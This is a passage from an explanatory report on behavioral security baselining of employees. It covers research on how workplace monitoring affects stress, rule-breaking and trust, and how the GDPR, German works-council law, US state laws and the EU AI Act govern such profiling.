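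The table lists lawful activities that employees could avoid because they are being baselined. The entries are inferred from how the systems work, not from measurements of employees' behavior.

| Lawful activity | How it could depart from an employee's habits |
|---|---|
| Reporting wrongdoing | Opening files outside the usual work, or a first email to a regulator or lawyer |
| Union activity | New contacts in other departments, or messages outside working hours |
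| Candid messages | Blunter wording than usual |
| Seeking medical or personal help | Unfamiliar websites, or a sudden change in working hours |
| Unusual but legitimate work | Helping another team, or repairing a failed system at night |

Suppose an accountant suspects that a manager is approving false invoices. She might open another department's records, stay late to read them and write to an outside lawyer for the first time. A dishonest employee collecting files to sell could behave in much the same way. If she knows that the software scores departures from her routine, she may decide not to investigate.

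Comparing employees with their colleagues would protect some people more than others. A system like Google's Facade would tend not to flag a change that a whole team makes, but it could still flag an accountant who acts alone. If the software also tracked who writes to whom, the first person to organize a union drive would stand out more than the twentieth person to join it.

Employees who become more cautious could make their own profiles stricter. An employee who downloads 40 files a day on average, with a usual variation of 10, gets an anomaly score of 2 for a day with 60 downloads. If she starts downloading closer to 40 files every day and the variation falls to 5, the same 60 downloads score 4, which would exceed a threshold of 3. Nobody appears to have tested whether employees respond to baselines this way.

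### Studies of productivity monitoring

Most research on monitored employees concerns productivity monitoring, not security. Two meta-analyses pool many such studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), a working paper, combined 73 samples totaling 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples. The table gives the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome, with the 95% confidence interval in parentheses. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

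| Outcome | 2020 meta-analysis | 2022 meta-analysis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Overall performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Rule-breaking and similar conduct | Not reported | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

These effects are small. If the monitored and unmonitored groups were the same size and stress followed a bell curve in each, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored person had about a 56% chance of being more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one. The chance would be 61% with a correlation of 0.19 and 50% with no effect.

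Both analyses link monitoring to stress, and neither found a clear gain in overall performance. But Ravid and colleagues found a small gain in how well people did their assigned tasks (0.11). The two analyses presumably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress in field studies and none in laboratory studies, where people may work under observation for only a few minutes. But most of the field studies compared existing groups or relied on employees' own reports, and many took place in call centers. Jobs that employers monitor closely may be stressful for other reasons, so these studies don't show how much of the stress comes from the monitoring. Half of the studies in the analysis date from 2009 or earlier, before Gartner named UEBA.

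The table doesn't include chilling effects. The closest available measure is contextual performance, psychologists' term for voluntary contributions beyond assigned tasks, such as helping a colleague. Ravid and colleagues found no relationship between contextual performance and the presence of monitoring (−0.01). More invasive monitoring was associated with lower contextual performance (−0.19), but that estimate rests on four samples and its interval runs from −0.51 to 0.13, so the association could be due to chance.

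### Whether monitored people break more rules

In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues first surveyed more than 100 US employees. Monitored employees were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, work slowly on purpose and steal office equipment. The survey cannot show that monitoring caused this behavior, since an employer might introduce monitoring because staff already break rules.

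Thiel and colleagues then ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half the participants that they would work under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a series of tasks and an opportunity to cheat. Those who expected surveillance cheated more and were more likely to hold the person in charge of the surveillance responsible for their behavior. Thiel and colleagues attribute the cheating to this shift in responsibility, because people who feel less responsible for their conduct rely less on their own moral standards. The article gives no effect sizes for either study.

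The average correlation across studies is modest, at 0.09 in the 2022 meta-analysis. That figure comes from 11 samples, including work by Thiel and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their result. In a related experiment that points in the same direction, *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2022) found that an ethics code reduced misconduct, but that telling workers about monitoring largely cancelled the reduction.

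Monitoring can still deter particular offenses. Thiel and colleagues cite research in which it reduced theft by restaurant workers, and they suggest it works best when a specific kind of misconduct brings an immediate response. Much of the rule-breaking in these studies is also minor, such as long breaks or private web browsing, so they are weak evidence that baselining turns honest employees into data thieves.

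### How far the results apply to security baselines

Security baselining could have weaker or stronger effects than productivity monitoring, depending partly on whether it gives employees feedback. In the 2022 meta-analysis, monitoring with feedback had a correlation of 0.27 with stress, while monitoring without feedback had almost none (−0.02). A baseline that runs silently gives no feedback, so it might be less stressful. A system that repeatedly interrupts people to confirm their identity, as IdentityMailer would, might be more stressful.

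A low productivity score may lead to an awkward conversation, whereas an anomaly score can lead to a fraud investigation. An employee can also work toward a productivity target, but can satisfy a baseline only by staying predictable. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences on employees' behavior.

Direct evidence on security monitoring is scarce. In the most relevant study, *My Privacy for their Security*, Stegman, Trottier and colleagues (2022) surveyed 258 people in Canada and the United States whose employers required security software on their devices, and interviewed 22 others. The products ranged from secure connections with the company network to tools that analyze behavior on the device, so only some of them resembled UEBA.

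In the survey, 32% of respondents were slightly or extremely concerned about their privacy, 38% were neutral and 29% were unconcerned. Twenty-seven percent were uncomfortable with at least one of five kinds of data collection, such as location tracking and recording which websites they visited.

Ten of the 22 people interviewed said they had significantly changed how they used their devices because of the software, three reported a moderate change and nine reported none. The changes included using a phone or second computer for private browsing, keeping personal files off the work device and not saving passwords for private accounts there. One person worried that the software was storing searches related to medical appointments and didn't know who could see them.

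Most of these changes are not chilling effects in the strict sense. Someone who reads personal email on a phone instead of a work laptop is still doing the same lawful activity, and many security teams would welcome the switch. The activity is lost when an employee has no private device available or decides that a search isn't worth the risk. Stegman and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

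The researchers recruited mainly through their own LinkedIn and Facebook contacts, and most participants had worked or studied in IT. They chose interviewees with a range of views on privacy controls, so "10 of 22" is not an estimate for employees in general. The study had no comparison group without security software.

Fear of misuse is sometimes reasonable. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 sources, describes how the retailer H&M kept records on the health and family problems of employees in Nuremberg. The extent of the records became clear only after they were accidentally exposed on a network drive.

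No published experiment appears to compare employees under UEBA, keystroke authentication or an insider threat program with similar employees who are not. *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (2024), a research review, warns that intrusive monitoring and profiling are likely to cause stress and may be counterproductive. It also says it is unclear how employees would perceive such profiling and what effects their perceptions would have.

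### When employees accept security monitoring

Employees have their own reasons to want protection from people who commit fraud in their names, and a baseline can provide evidence in their favor, as it did in Flynt's simulated account takeover. Employees might therefore put up little resistance to a baseline if their employer discloses it, restricts it to security and uses it to protect account holders.

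Five of the 22 people interviewed said they trusted their employer and considered the data collection necessary. Ten expressed distrust, but Stegman and colleagues found that even they accepted the need for security. Their main complaint was that employers did not explain what the software collected.

*How perceptions of justice affect security attitudes*, which draws on a randomized field test, reports that attitudes to surveillance at work depended on trust, perceived fairness, how serious people thought the threat was and how well they thought surveillance kept the workplace secure. The last factor could make employees less supportive of baselining, because if most alerts are false, employees who hear about them may conclude that the system doesn't work.

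#### Transparency

Of the three conditions, disclosure has the most evidence. Across 13 samples with 3,559 people, Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between more transparent monitoring and more positive attitudes at work. *Clarifying the effects of Internet monitoring on job attitudes* (2006) reports a field experiment that followed employees over time. Advance notice affected how much they trusted their employer after monitoring began, and trust in turn affected job satisfaction, commitment and plans to leave.

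Better attitudes do not necessarily mean less stress, and Ravid and colleagues found only two studies that tested whether transparency affects stress, which were too few to analyze.

Full disclosure could also unsettle people at first. Thirteen of the 22 interviewees underestimated what their security software collected. All five users of one product thought it only provided a secure connection, although it also monitored applications and inspected traffic. After the researchers explained the products' features, half of the interviewees said they were concerned, a larger share than in the survey. The explanation may have caused some of this difference, but the way the researchers selected interviewees and their focus on the products that collected the most data may also have contributed.

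#### Purpose

A protective purpose may make monitoring more acceptable, but this is less certain. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring for administrative or safety reasons had a slightly positive relationship with attitudes (0.05, from only three samples), while monitoring to judge performance or prevent losses had a negative one (−0.20).

A security baseline used to detect both stolen accounts and dishonest employees fits only partly in either the safety or the performance category. The safety category covers protection from harm, but its examples include police body cameras and video recordings made to study how people do a job. The performance category includes theft prevention.

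The results on stress are no clearer. Ravid and colleagues write that monitoring significantly increased stress whatever its purpose, but their interval for administrative and safety monitoring, based on four samples, runs from −0.04 to 0.37. That range includes both no effect and a larger effect than the average, so it does not show that protective monitoring is harmless.

Later work has not found that a stated purpose helps much. The 2022 meta-analysis had too few studies to compare monitoring in employees' interests with monitoring in the employer's. *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (Siegel, König and Jörg, 2025) surveyed blue-collar workers at 29 German companies (365 according to the abstract, 391 according to the methods section). It covered 15 kinds of monitoring, such as tracking how fast people worked. More monitoring was associated with more stress, and there was no evidence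 that this link depended on whether workers saw the purpose as control or as support. Having a say through a supervisor or works council, which represents a company's employees, made no detectable difference either. The survey did not cover security as a purpose.

Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes an experiment by Holt, Lang and Sutton in which people judged employers from descriptions. Participants saw companies with heavy monitoring as less ethical, and the usual justifications did not improve their judgment of these companies.

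Employees may also doubt that an employer will keep to the stated purpose of monitoring. According to Gelman and colleagues, Barclays introduced software that gave managers anonymized data about time at desks and later extended it to individual productivity. In *Kumar v Hansen*, an employer used records from security products when it dismissed an employee over working hours. An employee who knows of such cases has reason to treat a security baseline as productivity monitoring.

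#### Control

People react better to monitoring when they have some control over how and when it happens. Ravid and colleagues found that control correlated at 0.26 with perceived fairness and −0.15 with a sense of invaded privacy. This is the hardest condition for a security baseline to meet, because someone who steals an employee's account could also use the employee's option to switch the monitoring off.

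Employers can still give staff some control that would be of little use to an intruder. They can let staff mark some meetings as private, as Google does with Facade, or choose between several kinds of step-up check. Half of the people Stegman and colleagues interviewed wanted to see the data the software had collected about them, and half of those wanted to see it only once. Showing employees their data once, in person and with proof of identity, would not give an intruder continuing access to the profile.

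Fair treatment in general may matter as much as the design. In the cheating experiment, Thiel and colleagues varied how respectfully the administrator behaved and whether participants received the promised cash reward. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated cheated less than those who did not.

### Effects on security itself

If employees avoid monitored systems, the employer may lose some of the protection it wanted. The interviews show that people move private activity to other devices. Those with security software on their own devices also said they switched it off after work, and two did so to protect their families' privacy. This leaves the device less protected until they next work.

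Moving private activity elsewhere could improve a baseline. In the Enron test, people who mixed private and professional email could expect more false alarms, so an account used only for work should be easier to model. But employees may also move work conversations, such as discussions of invoices, to a private chat app because it feels safer. The company would then lose the record and the chance to spot an impostor in the conversation. Stegman and colleagues did not report this happening, so it remains a plausible risk.

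Employees could do more damage by not reporting their mistakes. An employee who types a password into a fake sign-in page and reports it within minutes gives the security team a chance to lock the intruder out, whereas the Unatrac intruder had two weeks. But someone who expects a report to start an investigation into their own conduct may say nothing. Gelman and colleagues describe people who cause harm unintentionally as the largest group of insider threats and attribute 80% of their actions to human error, so an employer has a lot to gain from honest reports. None of the studies described here measured whether baselining makes employees less willing to report their mistakes.

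If monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct, as Thiel and colleagues suggest, they might also leave it to the software to notice a suspicious payment request. Thiel and colleagues studied cheating, however, and nobody appears to have tested whether the effect extends to noticing suspicious requests.

Profiling could also do harm by making employees resentful. *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives* presents a computer model in which employees who feel unsupported are more likely to become disgruntled insiders, and better support reduces the number of incidents. The model draws on three real incidents, an exploratory survey, published data and assumptions that its developers call "simple (but arguable)". It shows how heavy monitoring could add to the threat if employees took it as a lack of support, but it does not measure how often that happens.

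## What the law requires of employers who profile staff for security

A European employer generally has to justify a behavioral baseline before building it. A private employer in the United States may usually monitor its own systems, but state laws and labor law restrict some kinds of data and some decisions based on the monitoring. None of the laws described here bans security profiling outright. Most were not written with typing or writing profiles in mind, so how they apply is often open to interpretation.

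### May the employer collect the data?

#### Legitimate interest and consent in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, including activity logs under an employee's name. Consent is a weak basis at work because the GDPR requires it to be freely given, and an employee who fears losing a job or a promotion can hardly refuse. Consent is also poorly suited to security because anyone, including an impostor who has been hired, can withdraw it at any time.

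Most private employers would therefore rely on legitimate interest, which involves a test in three steps.

1. The employer must have a genuine and lawful interest.
2. The data must be necessary for it, meaning that no less intrusive method would work about as well.
3. The interest must outweigh the rights of the people whose data the employer uses.

The GDPR's preamble names network security as a legitimate interest, so an employer can easily show that it has one. It is harder to show that monitoring every employee all day to find a rare impostor is necessary and proportionate, especially if more than 99 in 100 alerts concern genuine staff.

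In December 2024 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined a real estate company €40,000 for excessive surveillance of its employees. The company's software logged inactivity whenever an employee did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time of 3 to 15 minutes, according to Lewis Silkin's *Real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025). It also tracked websites and took regular screenshots, as PILA's *French supervisory body fines real estate company for excessive employee monitoring* (2025) reports. The company had installed cameras to prevent theft, but that purpose did not excuse continuously recording images and sound in work and break areas.

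In January 2024 the CNIL announced a €32 million fine against Amazon's French warehouse business over data from employees' handheld scanners. One indicator flagged interruptions of one to ten minutes. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Watching the clock*, the CNIL found that Amazon could not base three such indicators on legitimate interest, partly because it already had plenty of other real-time data for managing quality and safety. Amazon disagreed and reserved the right to appeal (Insurance Journal, 2024), so the decision is better evidence of the regulator's position than of settled law.

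Both cases mainly concerned productivity. But the raw data behind a typing profile would reveal the same pauses, so an employer would have to show that it does not use them to measure productivity.

#### Impact assessments

The GDPR requires employers to carry out a data protection impact assessment before they start any profiling that is likely to create a high risk for people. Systematic monitoring of staff will usually meet this test. The employer must describe the system, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to employees and say how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the regulator. The French real estate company breached the article on impact assessments, among others, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines.

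The United Kingdom has kept a version of the GDPR. In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the UK Information Commissioner's Office gives keystroke monitoring as an example of processing that requires an impact assessment. It also tells employers to choose the least intrusive method that achieves their purpose.

#### When typing data are biometric

The GDPR treats behavioral data as biometric if technical processing lets it be used to identify a person or confirm their identity. A typing profile built to recognize an employee is probably biometric data, though a log of key presses alone is not. The regulation prohibits using biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless a special exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one. An employer would need explicit consent, despite its weaknesses, or a basis in employment law or a collective agreement.

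An employer might argue that its profiles fall outside the definition because a typing check with an error rate of 10% hardly "confirms" anyone's identity. That argument would undermine its claim that the profiles are necessary for security.

Regulators and courts have been strict about biometrics at work. In February 2024 the UK regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop scanning the faces and fingerprints of more than 2,000 workers to record their attendance, because the company had not shown why less intrusive methods, such as ID cards, would not be enough. A Berlin labor court of appeal ruled in 2020 that an employee could refuse to use a fingerprint time clock, because the employer could record working hours without biometric data. Security is a stronger reason than timekeeping, but the employer would still have to explain why other identity checks are not enough.

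#### Federal communications law in the United States

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 prohibits intercepting the contents of electronic communications and limits access to stored ones. Two exceptions cover much of what employers do. One applies when a party to the communication consents, and employers usually get this consent by having staff acknowledge a monitoring policy. The other lets the provider of a communications service protect its rights and property, and may cover an employer that runs its own email system. Some states are stricter, such as California, which generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent.

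This law may not cover key timings, because they don't reveal what a message means. It may not even cover recording the keys themselves. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal court in California dismissed a wiretapping charge over a device that captured signals between a keyboard and its computer. The court reasoned that this local link was not a system affecting interstate commerce. Software that sends captured text over the internet, or reads private webmail, carries more legal risk.

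#### State biometric laws

Whether an employer needs permission to collect typing rhythm depends on how each state defines biometric data.

| State | Is typing rhythm covered? | Main consequence for an employer |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, if it contains identifying information | Larger businesses must give notice and respond to requests about the data |
| Colorado | Probably, because the definition includes behavioral characteristics | Consent, which the employer may require only for certain purposes |
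| Illinois | Probably not, because the law lists eyes, fingerprints, voice, hands and faces | If a system also uses listed data, it needs a written release, and employees can sue |
| Texas | Probably not, for the same reason | If a system also uses listed data, it needs notice and consent, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation |

Colorado's rules, in force since July 2025, come closest to separating security monitoring from productivity tracking. An employer may make consent a condition of employment if it needs the data to control access to secure software. It cannot require employees to let it keep the data to track how long they use an application. A continuous typing check could serve either purpose, so which one it served would depend on what the employer stores and who can see it.

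### Must it tell staff?

The GDPR requires employers to tell staff what data they collect, why, on what legal basis, how long they keep it and who receives it. Most European courts look to the European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) on this question. A private company had asked Bogdan Bărbulescu to set up a Yahoo Messenger account for customers' questions. The company monitored the account, found private messages and dismissed him for breaking a ban on personal use of company computers.

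In January 2016 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Romania by six votes to one, finding the monitoring reasonable in a disciplinary case. The court's Grand Chamber reversed that ruling in September 2017 (European Court of Human Rights, 2017). The Council of Europe's *Monitoring an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* explains that Romania's courts had not established whether the company warned Bărbulescu in advance that it might monitor his communications. They had therefore failed to protect his private life and correspondence.

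The Grand Chamber set out what national courts should examine:

- whether the employer gave clear notice before the monitoring began
- how extensive and intrusive the monitoring was
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons for it
- whether a less intrusive method was available
- what consequences the employee faced
- what safeguards the employee had, especially against the employer reading messages without warning

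The ruling does not prohibit monitoring, and it concerned the content of messages, which is more sensitive than key timings or sign-in hours. However, a policy that only bans private use would not satisfy the notice requirement, because it does not describe what the software records.

Covert monitoring can be lawful in exceptional cases. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted hidden cameras over supermarket tills because the manager had reasonable suspicions of serious theft. UK guidance also reserves covert monitoring for exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime. Covertly baselining every employee cannot meet that test, because the employer has no specific suspect when it starts.

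No general federal law in the United States requires private employers to tell employees about monitoring. New York has required notice since May 2022. Employers there must give new staff written notice that their email, telephone and internet use may be monitored, obtain an acknowledgment and post the notice where employees can see it. Penalties are $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. The law exempts some general system protection that does not target a particular person, but software that keeps a separate profile of each employee probably does not qualify. Connecticut and Delaware have similar notice laws.

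California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to notify employees when collecting their personal data. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to disclose when they use AI in employment decisions, including discipline and dismissal. A silent security alert might not trigger that duty, but using it to justify a dismissal probably would.

### Must it consult them?

German employees have the strongest rights over security profiling, provided they have elected a works council. The Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over introducing and using technology designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. Germany's Federal Labor Court interprets "designed" to include any technology capable of such monitoring, even if the employer wants it only for security.

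That covers almost every baseline discussed here. The employer must seek the council's agreement, not just inform it. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee with an independent chair decides. The council can ask a court to stop a system introduced without its agreement, and when it has to assess AI, it can bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense.

Employers and works councils usually negotiate a works agreement that specifies which data may be used, for what purposes and who may see the results. But an agreement cannot make excessive monitoring lawful. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a German case that works agreements must meet the GDPR's requirements, including necessity, and that national courts must be able to review this fully. Where staff have not elected a works council, the employer has no one to negotiate such an agreement with, but the GDPR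 still applies.

UK law gives workers no comparable veto. The regulator's guidance says employers should seek the views of workers or their representatives when they plan monitoring, unless they have a good reason not to.

In the United States, employers with unionized staff may have to bargain over new monitoring because it can affect working conditions, particularly if it can lead to discipline. Other private employers generally have no duty to consult their staff.

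### May a machine decide?

Under the GDPR, an employer usually may not let a machine alone make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on an employee. Exceptions exist for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent, but the employee normally keeps the right to human review. The restriction would cover automatic dismissal or a long suspension without pay, but not a request for an extra verification code. Locking a session for an hour is a less clear case, because the effect depends on what the employee loses.

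A decision may still count as automated even if a person reviews it at the end. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, an anomaly score could count as the decision if managers nearly always follow it. Automated action against workers can lead to large fines, such as the €824.99 million Dutch fine against Uber.

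The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this rule. Employers may now make more decisions automatically, as long as they inform people and let them contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for special categories of data, so a decision based on a biometric typing profile could face stricter rules than one based on sign-in times.

#### California's new rules

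California has gone further than most US states, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required employers to notify workers before using AI in employment decisions. He considered that duty too burdensome, according to Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) lists the bill as finally defeated in March 2026.

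A revised version, SB 947, became law on September 30, 2026, and takes effect on July 1, 2027. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one primarily, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports. The employee must then receive a written notice and can ask for a description of the data the system mainly used, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty.

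For an employee accused because of an anomaly score, the requirement for corroboration is probably more valuable than the penalty. A reviewer who only confirms that the score was high would add no supporting information. But before a decision is made, SB 947 does not give an employee under covert review a general right to know about each alert. Companies and unions can also agree to different terms if their contract explicitly waives the law's protections.

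California's privacy regulations separately require larger businesses to assess the risks when software systematically observes employees to infer things such as their behavior, reliability or performance. A personal baseline appears to fit that description. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and companies have until the end of 2027 to assess systems they were already using. From January 2027, a business that lets technology replace or substantially replace human judgment in decisions such as suspension or dismissal must also give employees notice beforehand and, in many cases, a way to opt out or appeal to a person.

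Newsom signed two narrower surveillance bills alongside SB 947. AB 1883 prohibits AI surveillance tools that infer emotions or collect data from the nervous system, with exemptions for some federal and aircraft work, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026). A security product that adds a stress score to its typing check could violate AB 1883. AB 1331 generally prohibits surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms, so it has little bearing on baselining.

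Other states have rejected broader rules. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in March 2025 that would have covered some employment decisions.

### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The AI Act classifies systems by what their provider intends them to do. It bans a few uses and imposes extra duties for those it calls high-risk. Two areas on its list of high-risk uses (Annex III), worker management and biometrics, could cover behavioral baselines.

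The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain the most detailed interpretation of these categories. The guidelines are not law and may change. The Commission said it would adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide. The table applies the draft to several functions a security product might have.

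| What the system does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compares typing with the account owner's profile, only to confirm identity | Not high-risk | The law excludes biometric verification |
| Searches many typing profiles to find who wrote a fraudulent message | High-risk | The draft describes this as remote biometric identification |
| Watches accounts exclusively to protect company assets | Not high-risk | The draft excludes this from worker monitoring |
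| Scores how likely each employee is to break workplace rules | High-risk | The draft includes "employee risk profiling" |
| Infers anger or other emotions from typing | Banned at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Typing rhythm counts as biometric data under the AI Act |
| Infers fatigue from typing | Not emotion recognition | Fatigue is a physical state |

#### The exceptions for identity and security

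The verification exception fits a typed password better than it fits a silent check that runs all day. The European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) limits the exception to systems whose "sole purpose" is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The definition of verification in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, requires a one-to-one comparison but doesn't mention whether the person notices it, so a continuous check could meet that definition.

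The draft guidelines make the answer less certain. They describe verification as comparison with data stored on the person's own device or card, or in an encrypted database to which only that person holds the key. A company server that stores everyone's typing profiles would not match this description. Another exception, for biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity, might still apply.

A system that looks for "insider threats" is harder to classify because the same software can be described as protecting company assets or as profiling employees' risk, and the draft classifies those differently. The word "exclusively" suggests that the employer can no longer rely on the exception if managers also use the results to assess staff. It is unclear whether one disciplinary case would be enough to lose it.

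According to the draft, human review does not change the classification. A system that profiles people also cannot use the exemption for listed systems that pose little risk. A baseline is a profile, so a baselining product that falls under Annex III would have to meet the full requirements.

The draft gives software that infers emotions from text, including by stylometry, as an example of a system that does not use biometric data. The ban on emotion recognition would therefore seem to cover software that infers an employee's anger from typing rhythm, but not software that infers it from wording. The GDPR still applies to both kinds of software.

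#### The dates after the 2026 changes

The ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since February 2, 2025. The duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

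Systems already on the market or in service before the new date are exempt from most of these duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to make high-risk systems intended for them comply. The exemption for existing systems gives private employers an incentive to install one before December 2027, although it may be unclear whether frequent software updates count as a significant change.

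Once the duties apply, an employer must assign trained people to oversee a high-risk system and must inform workers and their representatives before using it. The provider must manage risks, document the system and test its accuracy. EU countries may keep or adopt rules that protect workers better, so the AI Act does not weaken the powers of German works councils.

### How long may data be kept?

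The GDPR lets employers keep personal data only as long as they need it for the stated purpose, but sets no fixed period. This can conflict with baselining, because accuracy often improves with a longer history. IdentityMailer, for example, would need about a year of an average office worker's email to reach its best published results.

In the Amazon case, the CNIL considered it excessive to keep all the scanner data and the resulting statistics for every worker for 31 days. Yet it recommends keeping ordinary security logs for six months to a year. The difference suggests that the data's purpose and level of detail matter more than how many days it is kept. An employer could more easily defend keeping sign-in records for several months to investigate intrusions than keeping the timing of every keystroke for the same period.

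The AI Act, by contrast, requires employers to keep the automatic logs of a high-risk system for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. These logs record how the system operated and need not include all the raw behavior it analyzed.

US rules vary by state. When employers use automated systems in employment decisions, California's employment discrimination regulations, in force since October 2025, require them to keep the data from those systems for four years. That could include an anomaly score that contributed to a dismissal. Texas requires employers that hold fingerprints or other listed biometric data for security to destroy the data within a year after that purpose ends, which the law presumes happens when the employee leaves. The Texas rule probably doesn't cover typing rhythm.

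### May data collected for security be used for discipline?

European employers must collect data for a specific purpose and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. They can usually use a security log to investigate the theft it was meant to detect, but probably cannot search it for long lunch breaks. The UK guidance allows a new use when monitoring reveals something that no employer could reasonably ignore, such as a crime or gross misconduct.

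Germany's Federal Labor Court has ruled in two cases on whether employers can use monitoring records as evidence against staff. In 2017 it rejected the dismissal of a web developer whose employer had recorded all his keystrokes and taken regular screenshots. The developer had admitted some private use of the computer, but the court excluded the records because the employer had no concrete suspicion against him when it installed the software. In 2023 it allowed recordings from an openly installed camera as evidence of deliberate misconduct, even if the employer had not fully complied with data protection law.

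In Germany, it therefore matters a great deal whether the employer monitored staff openly and whether it had grounds for suspicion, but an employer may still be able to use data it collected unlawfully. If a works agreement forbids disciplinary use of the data, the employee has a stronger objection, though a court might still admit the evidence.

Private employers in the United States have more freedom to reuse security data, because no general rule limits the data to the purpose for which they were collected, and employers can dismiss most employees without giving a reason. California is a partial exception because its privacy law limits uses that people would not reasonably expect.

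The National Labor Relations Act protects most private employees nationwide when they act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Employers may not punish them for this, spy on their organizing or give the impression of spying. A baseline that flags new contacts between departments could accidentally detect the start of a union drive. Learning of the drive this way is not necessarily unlawful, but starting an investigation because of the drive could be.

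In a 2022 memo, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board proposed a stricter test that would have presumed some intrusive monitoring unlawful. An acting successor withdrew the memo in February 2025. The statute still protects employees, but they have to show interference under the existing rules.

Disability law can also limit how an employer responds to an alert. If a tremor makes an employee repeatedly fail a typing check, an employer covered by the Americans with Disabilities Act may have to offer another way to prove identity.

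### One typing check in Germany and in Texas

Suppose a private company with 1,000 office workers wants to check everyone's typing rhythm throughout the day. The software stores each employee's key timings and profile on a company server, but not the text they type. It sends alerts to security staff, who decide what to do. The company has a German office with a works council and a Texas office without a union.

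| Question | Germany | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| May it collect the data? | Only with a GDPR legal basis and, because the profiles are probably biometric, a special exception | Probably yes |
| Must it tell staff? | Yes, in detail and in advance | No general duty, but notice and consent reduce the risk under wiretapping law |
| Must it consult them? | Yes, and it needs the works council's agreement or a conciliation decision | No |
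| May a machine decide? | Not on dismissal or similarly serious measures, in general | No general ban for private employers |
| How long may it keep the data? | As long as the security purpose requires | No fixed limit for typing rhythm |
| May it use the data for discipline? | Only within limits of purpose and proportionality | Usually, except to punish protected activity or to discriminate |

The German version would probably be unlawful as described. The company would be collecting biometric data from 1,000 people it does not suspect of anything, and a court could ask why it did not use a less intrusive identity check. The 2017 keystroke ruling is an imperfect precedent because that employer captured text and screenshots and used them against the employee, but it shows how skeptical the Federal Labor Court is of constant monitoring without suspicion.

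A narrower check would be more likely to be lawful, for example one limited to employees who approve large payments and covered by a detailed works agreement. The company would still need an impact assessment and a valid exception for biometric data. The AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply to the system, even if it counted as high-risk, if the company put it into service before December 2, 2027, and did not significantly change its design.

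The same system would probably be lawful in Texas. The state's biometric law does not list typing rhythm, its consumer privacy law excludes employees' work data, and the software does not record what people write. If the company changed the settings to capture text, it would have to look more closely at wiretapping law. The company would also need to keep reports of unusual contacts or activity away from managers who might use them against people organizing a union.

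The company's obligations also depend on where the employee works. If the Texas office employs someone who works from home in Colorado, it probably needs that person's consent to build the typing profile. If it dismisses a remote employee in California after July 1, 2027, mainly because of the system's score, a person must corroborate the decision with other information.

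## How employers run these systems, and what they can use instead

No government or academic survey appears to have measured how many employers build security baselines of individual employees. The only recent figure for UEBA use comes from Exabeam, which sells it. *From Human to Hybrid*, based on a survey of more than 1,000 cybersecurity professionals, puts use at 44% of organizations. Exabeam has a commercial interest in this result and presents the other 56% as having a dangerous gap. The figure also doesn't show what behavior the products profile, which may be only sign-ins and file access.

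### How many employers monitor staff and how many tell them

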